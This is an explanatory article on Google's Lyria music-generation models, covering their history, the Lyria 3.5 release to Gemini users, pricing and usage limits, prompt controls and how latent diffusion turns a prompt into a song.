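# Google's Lyria 3.5 music model and its release to all Gemini users

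## What is Lyria, and what came before version 3.5?

Google released Lyria 3.5 to all users of Gemini, its AI assistant, on 4 September 2026. The model turns a written description or a picture into a finished song. Software developers got access the same day, as Google announced in *Create your best tracks yet with Lyria 3.5 in Gemini* (2026).

Lyria is a family of music generation models from Google DeepMind, the company's AI research division. Google introduced the first model in November 2023, when only a small group of YouTube creators could use it. Over the next three years, Google extended access in stages to every adult with the Gemini app, and the maximum track length grew from 30 seconds to about three minutes.

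### Models, prompts, APIs and watermarks

A music generation model is a computer program that gets its behaviour from training rather than from hand-written rules. Its developers run a very large number of recordings through the program and adjust its internal numbers until the new audio it produces resembles them. The user describes what to make in a prompt, using text with or without images. *A new way to express yourself*, by the Google product managers Yawili and Hamed Torres (2026), gives the example "a comical R&B slow jam about a sock finding their match".

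Computers made music long before Lyria, mostly in one of two ways. Some programs write notation or its digital equivalent, MIDI, which specifies each note, when to play it and how loudly. A musician or synthesiser then has to turn these instructions into sound. Other programs choose and line up loops, which are short recordings that musicians made earlier.

Lyria generates audio directly, so there is no underlying score for the user to edit. The current version outputs stereo audio at 44.1 kHz, the same rate as a CD, according to Google's developer guide *Generate music with Lyria 3.5*. That means 44,100 numbers a second for each of two channels, or about 2.6 million for a 30-second clip, and together they have to produce a voice, a drum kit and a bass line that keep time with one another. Google DeepMind's *Transforming the future of music creation* (2023), the post that introduced the first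 Lyria, explains that it is hard to keep a piece coherent across phrases and verses, and that music is much harder to generate than speech because several voices and instruments often sound at once.

An API, or application programming interface, is a fixed set of commands that one program can use to send requests to another. A company that makes a video editor, for example, can use the Gemini API to send a prompt to Google's servers and get a song back inside its own product, so its customers don't need to open Gemini.

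Google has put SynthID, an audio watermark that software can detect but listeners do not notice, into Lyria's output since the first version. According to Google DeepMind's 2023 description, the software converts the sound wave into a spectrogram, a picture of how the mix of frequencies changes over time, and adds the watermark there. The designers meant it to survive MP3 compression, added noise and changes of speed.

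### Dream Track and the first Lyria

Google DeepMind and YouTube unveiled Lyria on 16 November 2023. It was first used in Dream Track, an experiment in YouTube's short-video format, Shorts. A creator typed in an idea and picked one of nine artists who had agreed to take part, including Charli XCX, John Legend, Sia and T-Pain. Lyria then generated a soundtrack of up to 30 seconds, producing the words, the backing and an imitation of the artist's voice all at once. In *An early look at the possibilities as we experiment with AI*, YouTube said it was limiting the trial to "a small group of select US creators". The BBC's *YouTube tests AI tool that clones pop stars' voices* put their number at about 100 and called the imitations in YouTube's two sample videos passable but clearly inferior.

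Google DeepMind built a different set of tools for musicians in YouTube's existing Music AI Incubator, a group of artists, songwriters and producers who tested prototypes. One tool turned a sung melody into a horn line, and another turned chords from a MIDI keyboard into a choir. These tools became Music AI Sandbox, which stayed closed to the public for well over a year.

By October 2024 Google had shifted Dream Track's focus from cloned voices to instrumental soundtracks for creators in the United States, as Google DeepMind reported in *New generative AI tools open the doors of music creation* (2024). The same post introduced a new version of MusicFX DJ, a tool for playing generated music live. Its model generates each new clip from the music it has just produced and the player's prompts, whereas ordinary DJ software mixes existing tracks. The player can keep several prompts active and adjust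 the weight of each with a slider to move gradually from one style to another. The model is now called Lyria RealTime.

### Lyria 2 and Speech to Song

Lyria 2 arrived on 24 April 2025, inside a wider release of Music AI Sandbox. Google DeepMind's *Music AI Sandbox, now with new features and broader access* (2025) invited musicians, producers and songwriters in the United States to sign up. The Sandbox had three main functions:

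- Create made new samples from a description, and accepted the musician's own lyrics along with a tempo and a key.
- Extend continued a clip that the musician had uploaded or generated.
- Edit changed the mood or style of a whole clip or of a chosen part.

New clips ran to roughly 30 seconds, according to *Music Generation for Pros*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The tool was for people who already made music. Adrie, one of the musicians Google quoted in its announcement, had mixed feelings about AI and said, "It's not as simple as typing a prompt and getting a perfect song". Ten months later, Google offered a product that generated a song from a typed prompt.

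On 20 May 2025, Google widened access slightly by opening Lyria 2 to creators on YouTube Shorts and to businesses on Vertex AI, its cloud service for companies that build with its models (Collins, 2025, *Fuel your creativity with new generative media models and tools*). Developers got Lyria RealTime through an API at about the same time, so Google was selling generated music for use in other people's software more than a year before Lyria 3.5.

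In September 2025 YouTube added Speech to Song, which uses Lyria 2 to turn a line of dialogue from an existing video into a soundtrack for a new one. The user picks a mood, such as chill or danceable, and the result credits the creator of the original video, according to YouTube's *Unpacking the magic of our new creative tools* (2025). It is slightly unclear where the feature was first available. *YouTube rolls out AI tool that can turn speech into songs*, from the trade news site Music Business Worldwide, says all the new YouTube tools launched first in the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, but YouTube listed those countries only for its video generator.

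### Lyria 3 in the Gemini app

Until early 2026, most of Lyria's features were available only to people with some connection to YouTube, the music business or software development. On 18 February 2026, Google added Lyria 3 to the Gemini app as a beta. Yawili and Hamed Torres opened it to all users aged 18 and over, in English, German, Spanish, French, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Portuguese. It came to desktop computers first and to phones over the following days. Subscribers to Google's paid plans (AI Plus, AI Pro and AI Ultra, in rising order of price) got higher limits.

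A user could describe a genre, a mood or an inside joke, or upload a photo or video, and receive a 30-second track with cover art. Google listed three improvements over earlier Lyria models: the model wrote the lyrics, the user had more control over style, vocals and tempo, and the tracks were more realistic and complex. Dream Track had already produced lyrics from a typed topic in 2023. Yawili and Hamed Torres wrote that the aim was to give people a fun way to express themselves, not to create a musical masterpiece.

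Google also added Lyria 3 to Dream Track, which it began to offer outside the United States. Music Business Worldwide noted in *Google just launched Lyria 3* that the new model focuses on original vocals, whereas the first Dream Track copied the voices of named stars.

Lyria 3 Pro followed five weeks later, on 25 March (Google, *Create longer musical tracks in the Gemini app with Lyria 3 Pro*, 2026). It raised the limit on track length from 30 seconds to three minutes and let users ask for an intro, verse, chorus or bridge by name. The app could now make tracks structured like pop songs, which a 30-second clip has little room for.

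Lyria 3 Pro was also a paid feature in the Gemini app. Google's *Lyria 3 Pro* promised it to paying subscribers first. On launch day, 9to5Google's *Gemini app now lets you create 3-minute songs with Lyria 3 Pro* listed daily allowances of 10 tracks for AI Plus, 20 for Pro and 50 for Ultra. But Google's *Expanding access to longer musical tracks in the Gemini app* (2026), a notice of 9 April, includes AI Plus, the cheapest of the three, among the plans that gained Lyria 3 Pro only then, along with various school, business and non-profit accounts. The notice does not list the free personal plan.

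Developers could use Lyria 3 and Lyria 3 Pro in a public preview through the Gemini API, according to Google's *Build with Lyria 3, our newest music generation model*. Google also added the models to Vids, its video-making app, and to a music platform it had bought a month earlier.

### From Riffusion to Flow Music

That platform began as Riffusion, a hobby project by Seth Forsgren and Hayk Martiros. They released it as open source, so anyone could read and reuse its code, and it went viral in December 2022. They turned it into a company, raised $4 million in October 2023 and took on the pop duo The Chainsmokers as advisers. In July 2025 they launched a successor, ProducerAI, which at first ran on the company's own model. This history comes from Music Business Worldwide's *Google acquires AI music platform*. In *Google Flow Music and Believe bring next-gen tools to artists* (2026), Forsgren,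 by then a Google product manager, wrote that he and his bandmates had wanted a tool to amplify their own creativity.

Google announced on 24 February 2026, six days after Lyria 3 reached Gemini, that ProducerAI was joining Google Labs, its division for experimental products. Roman (2026) did not use the word "acquisition" in *ProducerAI*, but Wilson Sonsini (2026), the law firm that represented Google in the deal, did. ProducerAI switched to a preview version of Lyria 3 for music and to other Google models for conversation, cover art and videos.

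ProducerAI differs from the Gemini app mainly in that the user makes a song by revising it in conversation with an AI agent. The user might ask for a simple beat, then a heavier bass, then added reverb, and perhaps a change of genre. ProducerAI had free and paid plans worldwide from the start, and when Lyria 3 Pro came out in March, Google offered it there to free users too. People without a subscription could therefore make longer songs with Google's best model that spring, but they had to know about a separate website.

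In April, Google renamed the platform Google Flow Music to match Flow, its video tool. 9to5Google's *Google renames brand-new ProducerAI music editor to ‘Google Flow Music’* describes the features that came with the new name, including replacing every chorus in a track at once and generating five versions of a guitar solo to choose from. In May, Google agreed with Believe, a company that distributes and develops recording artists, to offer Flow Music to artists on Believe and TuneCore, Believe's service for musicians who release their own work.

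The purchase put Google in direct competition with Suno and Udio, which specialise in generating songs from prompts. Suno raised $250 million in November 2025 at a valuation of $2.45 billion and reported annual revenue of $200 million, making it far larger than the firm Google bought. Udio has settled copyright suits with Universal Music Group and Warner Music Group and agreed to build licensed platforms with them, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Watch out, Suno*. Warner has also settled with Suno, but other cases against Suno and Udio continue.

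### Version 3.5, and what was new in September

Google first released Lyria 3.5 in Flow Music on 29 July 2026. Google (2026) claimed that the model produced richer and more natural melodies, lyrics that followed the prompt more closely, and more expressive singing with better pronunciation, and that it made a track's tempo and length easier to control. The announcement included no test results to support these claims. Flow Music was the only place to try the model for the next five weeks, as Android Authority noted in *Gemini hands Lyria 3.5 the mic* (2026).

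Adults had been able to turn a written description into a 30-second song with singing in the Gemini app since February, as 9to5Google's *Gemini app rolling out music generation for all with Lyria 3* (2026) reported at the time. When Lyria 3.5 reached the app on 4 September, it brought longer songs and, by Google's account, a better model. Some coverage made this sound like the arrival of music in Gemini. PPC Land, a marketing news site, told its readers that anyone with a Google account could now describe a song and get back a finished track with singing. The longer songs mattered most to people on the free plan, whom Google had not listed among those who could make three-minute tracks in March and April. Google now offered a choice of short or longer tracks in the app without requiring a subscription.

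## What did Google release in September 2026, and what can users control?

Google announced the 4 September 2026 release in a post of fewer than 200 words. It listed five products: the Gemini app (on the web and on phones), the Gemini API, Vids, Flow Music and AI Studio, a website where developers can try its models.

In the Gemini app, users can now select a genre or describe one in their own words, choose between singing and an instrumental, and choose a short or longer track. They can also start from a template by picking a sample track and changing its details, and Gemini then generates a new version. Google's examples range from background music to birthday songs.

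Tracks can be up to three minutes long, according to *Lyria 3.5*, Google's product page for the app. Lyria 3 Pro had the same limit in March. Each track comes with cover art from Nano Banana, Google's image generator, and users can download or share the result.

### The API release

Google's changelog for the Gemini API dates Lyria 3.5 to 3 September, a day before the public announcement. That evening, Google's developer documentation listed two new models, Lyria 3.5 Clip for 30-second pieces and Lyria 3.5 Pro for full songs, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs* (2026), a log of changes to the documentation. By the next morning, Google had replaced both with a single model for full songs, Lyria 3.5. For short clips, it now directs developers to Lyria 3 Clip, an older-generation model from March.

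Google's pages differ on how finished the model is. Google's developer page, *Lyria 3.5*, labelled it a preview on 4 September. PPC Land reported that the changelog also listed it as a public preview, but by late October the changelog described the same release as "generally available", Google's label for stable versions ready for commercial products. Google may have edited the entry in between. Developers care about the label because Google can withdraw a preview at short notice. In May 2026, for example, it gave users of one preview language model 18 days to move to the finished version.

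Tech Dev Notes recorded an API price of 8 cents a song when Google updated its price list on 4 September. The price is the same whatever the song's length, and there is no free tier, so a company that generated 1,000 songs would pay $80. It would also have to send 1,000 separate requests, because Google's batch service, which handles large jobs in bulk, does not accept Lyria requests.

### Who "all users" are

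Google wrote that Lyria 3.5 was available to "all users globally", but users must be at least 18. Google lets people subscribe to a Gemini plan from the age of 13 in most countries, so some teenagers pay for the app but can't make music with it. Administrators of work and school accounts can also switch Gemini off for their whole organisation, as Google explained when it extended Lyria 3 Pro in April.

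"Globally" means every country where Google offers the Gemini app, which is most of the world. In May 2026 Google sold its AI Pro and Ultra plans in more than 150 countries and territories, but not in mainland China or Russia.

It is less clear which languages work well. For Lyria 3 Pro, Google named the same eight languages as at the February launch, including English and Korean, but it named none in the September announcement. In the developer guide, Google explains only that the lyrics come out in the language of the prompt and that the model adapts its pronunciation, with a French love song as the example. A user can write a prompt in Italian or Swahili, but the guide doesn't indicate how good the singing will be.

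The potential audience is still very large. The Gemini app had 950 million monthly users in the second quarter of 2026, up from 750 million in February, according to The Decoder's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's next leap depends on building much larger base models*. That figure predates Lyria 3.5 and counts everyone who used the app for any purpose, so it is only an upper limit on the number of people making songs. If one user in a hundred made one track a month, the monthly total would be 9.5 million.

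### What free and paid accounts get

Free users get the longer tracks, and had them before September. By 26 May 2026, Google's help page listed five full tracks a day, each up to three minutes long, for people without a subscription. On 9 April, Google still named AI Plus as the cheapest consumer plan with longer tracks, so it must have opened them to free accounts between then and 26 May. The 15 April version of the help page doesn't narrow this down, because it listed only 30-second tracks, even for subscribers who could already make longer ones.

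PPC Land wrote that the September release removed "the subscription gate", comparing it with Vids, where Google had offered Lyria 3 to subscribers. In the Gemini app, Google had already dropped the subscription requirement by late May. The September release gave free users there the newer model and the new menus.

On 17 May, Google began replacing the daily counts with a single allowance that covers most of what a person does in the app. How much of it each request uses depends on how complex the prompt is, which features it needs and how long the chat has become. The allowance refreshes every five hours until the user reaches a weekly limit. Subscribers get a multiple of the free allowance.

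| Plan | 30-second tracks a day (old system) | Full tracks a day (old system) | Shared allowance (new system) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No subscription | 10 | 5 | Standard |
| AI Plus | 20 | 10 | 2 times standard |
| AI Pro | 50 | 20 | 4 times standard |
| AI Ultra | 100 | 100 | 20 or 80 times standard, depending on the subscription |

Google lists music among the features that use up the allowance faster, along with images, videos and long research reports. It does not say how much of the allowance a song uses or how large the standard allowance is, so users can't work out from the help page how many songs a free user can make in a week.

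The table allows a rough comparison between plans. Under the old system, AI Plus subscribers could make twice as many full tracks as free users, AI Pro subscribers four times as many, and AI Ultra subscribers 20 times as many. The new multiples are the same, except for the larger Ultra subscription. A paid plan therefore probably offers about the same advantage over the free plan as before for someone who uses Gemini only to make full songs.

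The change matters more to people who use Gemini for several things. Under the old system, a free user could generate 20 images in a day and still have five full songs left. Now images and songs share one allowance. Users soon complained that they were running out too quickly, and within about a week Google limited how much a single Gemini 3.1 Pro prompt could use, according to 9to5Google's *Google adjusts Gemini's new usage limits in response to complaints* (2026). Google also planned to sell extra credits to people who reach their limit.

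Google still publishes fixed limits for Workspace, its office software for organisations. Google's *About AI usage limits* lists three levels of monthly allowance for music: 20, 50 or 250 short clips, and 10, 20 or 100 full tracks.

### What a prompt can specify

The menus in the Gemini app cover genre, singing and length. Users have to describe anything more specific in the prompt. In its developer guide, Google advises being precise because vague prompts produce generic results.

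Most of the documented controls concern the sound. In a prompt, users can specify a genre, a mixture of genres, an era or particular instruments. They can set the tempo in words ("slow") or in beats per minute (BPM), and choose a key, the group of notes on which a piece is built, such as D minor. They can describe the mood with adjectives. For the voice, Google suggests stating whether it should be male or female, how high or low it should be, and its texture, such as breathy or raspy.

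Some of these requests are easier to check than others. Anyone with a metronome can check whether a song runs at 96 BPM, and a musician can identify the key by ear, but whether a track sounds "wistful" is a matter of opinion. The guide contains no figures on how often the model produces the requested tempo or key.

Users can control a song's structure with section tags or timestamps. Section tags are names in square brackets, such as [Verse], [Chorus] and [Bridge], that set the order of the parts but not their length. Timestamps assign each part to a stretch of the song, which is useful for video, where an editor may want the chorus to begin exactly when the picture changes. Google documents timestamps only in its developer guide. The Gemini app's product page mentions section tags as a way to lay out lyrics.

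Users can give the model a subject and have it write the lyrics, or supply their own. Google advises them to separate the lyrics clearly from the musical instructions. Otherwise the model must infer from context whether a phrase such as "softly now" is a direction to the singer or a line of the song.

Through the API, a prompt can also include up to ten images. A hotel might send photographs of its lobby and ask for quiet background music to match. The text limit is 131,072 tokens (the word fragments a language model divides its input into), or about the length of a novel.

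The API doesn't accept audio input, so a songwriter with a tune in mind can describe it but can't hum it, play it or upload a recording. Music AI Sandbox did accept uploaded clips.

### A one-minute song, line by line

Suppose a developer wants a one-minute song about a late ferry for a travel app. The prompt could read:

```
A one-minute folk-pop song at 96 BPM in D major. Warm, slightly comic.
Acoustic guitar, accordion and brushed drums. One low female voice.

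[0:00 - 0:10] Intro: accordion alone, no singing.
[0:10 - 0:30] Verse: guitar and drums come in. The singer describes
              the passengers asleep on the benches of a late ferry.
[0:30 - 0:50] Chorus: everyone plays, with two backing voices in
              harmony. Sing the chorus lyrics below.
[0:50 - 1:00] Outro: the drums stop. The accordion repeats the
              chorus tune quietly.

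Lyrics:
[Chorus]
Hold the ferry, hold the tide,
someone's running down the pier,
leave a lamp on the landward side,
we'll be singing till you're here.
```

The first line sets the length, genre, tempo, key and mood, and the second sets the instruments and the voice. The tempo has to fit the timestamps. At 96 BPM, with the usual four beats to a bar, each bar lasts 2.5 seconds, so the ten-second intro takes four bars, the verse and chorus eight each, and the outro four. At 100 BPM a bar would last 2.4 seconds, and the verse would have to begin partway through the fifth bar of the intro, so the model could not match both the timestamp and the beat.

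The prompt leaves the guitar and drums out of the intro so that their entrance marks the start of the verse. It gives only a subject for the verse, so the model has to write those lyrics. The developer supplied the lyrics for the chorus, which has four lines over eight bars. Each line therefore gets two bars, or five seconds, which is a comfortable pace for singing.

The outro is a harder request because the accordion has to repeat the melody sung in the chorus. The prompt doesn't specify that melody, and the model invents it while generating the song.

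Along with the audio, the API returns text containing the lyrics or a description of the song's structure in JSON, a standard format that programs can read. In this example, the developer would expect the text to include the model's new verse and the four lines of the chorus. An app could show these words while the song plays, but the developer would still have to listen to the track to check that the voice sings them.

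The audio arrives as a string of letters and digits, which the developer's program converts into a sound file. Google's documentation is inconsistent about the file type. The model's page and the table at the top of the developer guide list only MP3, a compressed format that discards some of the sound to save space. Further down in the guide, Google writes that developers can also request WAV, which normally keeps the sound uncompressed and is better for further editing. But the sample code that follows requests only "audio", without specifying WAV, so developers who need WAV will have to test whether the option works.

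Google's documentation is also inconsistent about the sampling rate. In March, the changelog gave 48 kHz for Lyria 3 Clip, while the current guide gives 44.1 kHz for both models. Both rates cover the full range of human hearing, so the difference matters mainly to editors who need to match the track to other recordings.

The song may also not last exactly a minute. In its list of limitations, Google writes only that a prompt can influence the duration.

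### What users can't change afterwards

If the ferry song is good except that the singer mispronounces "pier", the developer can't use the API to correct just that word, because each request produces a complete song and Google does not support changing it through further prompts. The developer can spell the word differently and send the whole prompt again. But even the same prompt can give a different result each time, so the second version may fix the word but lose the original tune.

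In practice, users can generate several versions and choose the best. Twenty attempts at the ferry song would cost $1.60, a small amount for a company, but the developer has to listen to all of them. In the Gemini app, each new attempt uses some of the shared allowance. The app's product page explains how to set up, download and share a track, but describes no way to change part of a finished one.

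Google recommends that developers try prompts on Lyria 3 Clip first because it is faster. This works for testing a genre or a combination of instruments. It is less useful for the ferry song, which needs a full minute, because the clip model always stops at 30 seconds. Lyria 3 Clip is also an older model, so Lyria 3.5 may handle the same prompt differently.

Google runs every prompt through safety filters, which block prompts that ask for things like a particular artist's voice or copyrighted lyrics.

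Flow Music gives users much more control over a track after the first version. Its AI agent and tools for replacing parts of a track would let the person who made the ferry song keep the verse and ask only for a new chorus.

Flow Music and the API both run Lyria 3.5, so it is unclear why the API restricts editing. Google describes the restriction in its developer guide as a limit of the current version of the model. If that is correct, Flow Music must use additional software or other models for its edits. Google may instead have chosen not to offer the editing functions through the API. The September announcement mentions no way to move a finished track from Gemini into Flow Music, so anyone who expects to revise a song is better off starting in Flow Music.

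## How does the model turn a sentence into a song?

Google has published little about how Lyria works. Most of what is public is in Google DeepMind's *Lyria 3* (2026), a model card, or short public document in which a developer describes a model's design, data, tests and limits. The card covers "Lyria 3 and subsequent versions", so it applies to Lyria 3.5, but it was last updated in March 2026, four months before Lyria 3.5 came out.

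The card describes the design in one sentence: "Lyria 3 utilizes latent diffusion, applied to temporal audio latents." A latent is a compressed numerical version of audio that software can turn back into sound. In latent diffusion, the model starts from random noise in this compressed form and removes the noise step by step, guided by the prompt. "Temporal" suggests that the latents follow the order of the song, with each group of numbers representing a short slice of time.

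Google trained the model on audio with text captions at different levels of detail, after filtering out duplicates and poor-quality recordings. The card also lists two later stages of training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train a model further on selected examples of what they want. In reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback, the model's output receives scores, and training makes high-scoring output more likely. Google lists both as measures against risk, so it is unclear how much they also improve the music. Google also does not explain whether the "critic" is a person or a program.

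Google adds in its developer guide that Lyria 3.5 works out a song's structure, such as the order of verses and choruses, before it generates any audio. The model also returns lyrics as text, which an audio diffusion model does not produce, so another component, probably a language model, must write them and may also plan the structure. Google does not describe this component. The Gemini app also seems to convert images into text. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Gemini's Music Generator*, it did this with pictures and videos before passing them to Lyria 3.

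Google has not published the model's size, the amount of music in its training data, the format of its latents or the number of noise-removal steps. But researchers have described latent diffusion in detail elsewhere, and the figures below come mainly from Stable Audio, Stability AI's family of music models. They illustrate the method, but Lyria's own figures may be very different.

### Compressing three minutes of sound

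At 44.1 kHz, three minutes of stereo audio contain 44,100 × 180 × 2 = 15,876,000 samples, or measurements of the sound wave.

A model could generate all these numbers directly, but much of the work would go into details that nobody can hear. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues described the same problem for pictures in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). Most of the data in a digital image encodes details that people can't see, yet a model that works on pixels has to process all of it. The researchers therefore split the job between one network that compresses images and another that generates new ones in compressed form. *Fast Timing-Conditioned Latent Audio Diffusion* (2024), an early Stable Audio paper, reports that the same division makes audio much faster to generate.

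An autoencoder does the compression. It has two neural networks, an encoder that turns audio into a latent and a decoder that turns the latent back into audio. During training, developers compare the rebuilt audio with the original and adjust both networks to reduce the difference. Evans, Zukowski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-form music generation with latent diffusion*, compared the strength of each frequency over time. They also trained other networks to tell rebuilt audio from real recordings, which pushed the decoder towards more convincing sound. The autoencoder limits the quality of the model's output, because everything the model generates passes through the decoder.

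Their encoder produces 21.5 groups of numbers, or frames, for each second of audio, so three minutes of music become 21.5 × 180 = 3,870 frames. The original audio has 7,938,000 points in time on each channel, which makes the compressed sequence about 2,050 times shorter.

A newer system, *Stable Audio 3* (Evans, Parker and colleagues, 2026), compresses time even more. It uses about 10.76 frames a second, with 256 numbers in each frame, so three minutes of audio take up about 1,937 frames, or 496,000 numbers. The sequence is 4,096 times shorter than the original, but the total count of numbers falls only 32-fold because each frame has to describe a longer stretch of sound.

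The shorter sequence saves a lot of computing. Both systems generate latents with a transformer, a neural network that can relate every part of its input to every other part. In a standard transformer, halving the number of frames cuts the number of comparisons between them to about a quarter.

### Learning to remove noise

The generator learns from damaged copies of real music. Developers take the latent of a recording, add a known amount of random noise and train a network to estimate the noise. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, showed that this produces high-quality images. With a latent in place of an image, their formula for adding the noise is:

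$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\epsilon$$

- $z_0$ is the latent of the original recording.
- $\epsilon$ is the noise, a set of random numbers of the same size as the latent. They come from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1.
- $t$ is the step, which runs from 1 (hardly any noise) to a maximum that the developers choose.
- $\bar{\alpha}_t$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the original remains at step $t$. It shrinks as $t$ grows.
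- $z_t$ is the noisy latent that results.

Suppose one number in the latent is 0.8, the noise for it is −0.5, and $\bar{\alpha}_t$ is 0.64. The square roots of $\bar{\alpha}_t$ and $1 - \bar{\alpha}_t$ are 0.8 and 0.6, so the noisy value is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = 0.34. The network receives 0.34 and has to estimate −0.5. If its estimate is right, the original value is (0.34 + 0.3) ÷ 0.8 = 0.8.

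The network can't work out the noise from the number 0.34 alone, so it has to use the rest of the latent. If a drum sounds on every beat of the surrounding bars, it probably sounds on this beat too, and whatever doesn't fit the pattern is probably noise. So to estimate noise well, the network has to learn patterns of rhythm, harmony and timbre from the recordings.

Developers measure its errors with a training loss, a number that they try to make as small as possible. Rombach and colleagues' version includes a text description:

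$$L = \mathbb{E}_{z_0,c,\epsilon,t}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

- $\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)$ is the network's estimate of the noise, given the noisy latent, the step and the caption.
- $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable internal numbers, its parameters.
- $c$ is the caption in numerical form.
- The double bars with the small 2 mean: subtract the estimate from the true noise, number by number, square the differences and add them up.
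- $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over many captioned recordings, random noises and random steps.

In the example, an estimate of −0.4 would be off by 0.1 and add 0.01 to the loss. During training, the software picks a recording and a step, adds noise, compares the network's estimate with the true value and changes the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this a huge number of times.

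To generate a song, the software starts with a latent that contains only noise. The network estimates the noise and the software removes a little of it. They repeat these steps until the latent is clean, and the decoder then turns it into audio.

The process needs many steps because pure noise is compatible with any song. If the network had to produce the finished latent at once, its best guess would be a blurred average of many songs. Small steps let it settle the broad outline before the details. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps for images. Evans and colleagues needed only 100 for music in 2024, and their model produced a piece of up to 4 minutes 45 seconds in 13 seconds on a graphics processor. Stable Audio 3's developers added a training stage that teaches the model to work in fewer steps. The largest version makes more than six minutes of music in under two seconds on a data-centre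 chip.

Both Stable Audio systems use variants of the method. The 2024 network learns to predict a mixture of noise and signal, while Stable Audio 3 uses flow matching, in which the network learns the direction from noise to music. Google has not disclosed which variant Lyria uses.

The random start explains why the same prompt can give a different song each time.

The method can also repair part of a song. In Stable Audio 3, a user can mark a few seconds, and the model regenerates only those. Evans and colleagues trained it for this by hiding random parts of recordings. The lack of editing in Google's API is therefore not due to an inherent limit of latent diffusion.

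### Making the music follow the prompt

A text encoder, another neural network, turns the prompt into numbers that the generator can use. Rombach and colleagues connected the encoder to the generator through cross-attention, a mechanism that lets each part of the latent draw on the words most relevant to it. Both Stable Audio systems also use cross-attention.

Developers can strengthen the influence of the prompt with a technique called classifier-free guidance. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, removed the description from some training examples at random, so one network learned to estimate noise both with and without it. During generation, the software asks for both estimates at every step and exaggerates the difference. *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) gives the formula in its common form:

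$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing) + s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing)\big]$$

Here $c$ is the user's prompt, $\varnothing$ is an empty prompt, $s$ is the guidance scale and $\tilde{\epsilon}$ is the estimate the software uses. If $s$ is 1, the formula returns the ordinary estimate for the prompt. Evans and colleagues set $s$ to 7 in 2024. Suppose the network estimates a number as 0.20 without the prompt and 0.25 with it. The guided estimate is 0.20 + 7 × 0.05 = 0.55, far above the network's own estimate of 0.25.

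If the prompt asks for an accordion, the difference between the two estimates reflects what that request changes, and guidance multiplies the difference. Ho and Salimans found that stronger guidance improved individual images but made them more alike. A music service faces the same choice between songs that match the request closely and songs that differ more from one another. Google does not publish its guidance setting.

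Guidance can only strengthen what the model has learned from its captions. For the 2024 model, Evans and colleagues built captions from random selections of each recording's listed tempo, genre, moods and instruments, so the model could respond to any of these without needing all of them. Google's captions "at different levels of detail" may serve a similar purpose, since Lyria has to handle both long technical descriptions and short requests such as "an upbeat birthday tune", an example from Google DeepMind's *Lyria 3* web page.

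The 2024 model took length as a separate input. It always generated 4 minutes 45 seconds of audio, with silence after the requested ending, and the software then trimmed the silence. Stable Audio 3 sets aside space according to the requested length, so short pieces take less computation.

### Why whole songs and clear singing are hard

A song has to return to earlier material, such as a chorus that may come back after a minute with the same tune and words. Listeners notice if it has changed. Developers trained most earlier models on segments of 10 to 30 seconds, so a training example rarely included both a chorus and its return. These models can generate longer pieces, but Evans and colleagues found that the results are coherent only from moment to moment.

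To solve this, they trained the generator on whole pieces. The first stage used sequences of up to 3 minutes 10 seconds and took 70,000 hours of processor time spread over many chips. The second used sequences of up to 4 minutes 45 seconds and took another 15,000 hours. They observed good musical structure only after the second stage, and it was still weaker when they asked for two-minute pieces. They suspected that many recordings of that length in their data were repetitive loops, so the model had fewer complete short songs to learn from.

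Diffusion has an advantage here because it generates the whole piece at once. In the ferry song from the previous section, the accordion has to repeat the chorus tune in the outro. A diffusion model that covers the full minute removes noise from the chorus and the outro together, and it can adjust either one to fit the other until the last step. This makes an exact repeat possible but doesn't guarantee it.

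Google's planning step could help by fixing the order and length of the sections in advance. Evans and colleagues found that instrumental music can acquire structure without such a plan if the training pieces are long enough. A plan matters more for a song with lyrics, because the words have to be assigned to sections.

Singing is difficult enough that both Stable Audio projects left it out. In their 2024 tests, Evans and colleagues excluded prompts that mentioned voices, and Stable Audio 3 makes only instrumental music and sound effects. The line "Hold the ferry, hold the tide" has seven syllables, but the text doesn't show how long each lasts or which note it falls on. The model has to work out both and keep the voice in time with the instruments.

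Compression makes clear pronunciation harder. At 21.5 frames a second, each frame covers about 47 milliseconds, and at 10.76 it covers about 93. The "t" in "tide" can be shorter than one frame, so a single frame may have to encode the consonant, the start of the vowel and everything the band is playing. If the consonant gets lost, the listener may hear "hide". A wrong word is usually more obvious than an unexpected guitar chord, which can pass for a creative choice.

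The model also needs the exact words of the lyrics in the right order. A short summary of the prompt can convey "warm folk-pop" but not four lines of lyrics. Google's first prominent text-to-music model relied on such a summary.

### MuLan and MusicLM

The summary came from MuLan, a 2022 Google model that links music and language. It has one network for audio and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training moves the embeddings of a recording and a matching description closer together and pushes mismatched pairs apart. A fast dance track should then be nearer to "energetic techno" than to "sad piano".

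MuLan helped with the shortage of music that has good descriptions, according to *Sparks of Large Audio Models* (2023). Google used it in MusicLM, which was introduced in January 2023 (Agostinelli, Denk and colleagues, *MusicLM*, 2023). *A Survey of AI Music Generation Tools and Models* (2023) explains that MusicLM needed no captions during training because it received the MuLan embedding of each recording. When a user typed a prompt, the software used the embedding of the text instead. This works because MuLan places the embeddings of matching music and text close together.

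MusicLM generated music as a sequence of tokens, which are entries from a fixed vocabulary of sound codes, rather than by diffusion. It predicted each token from those before it, much as a language model predicts the next word. It first produced coarse "semantic" tokens that outlined how the music would develop, then "acoustic" tokens that filled in the sound. The audio had a sampling rate of 24 kHz and stayed consistent for several minutes.

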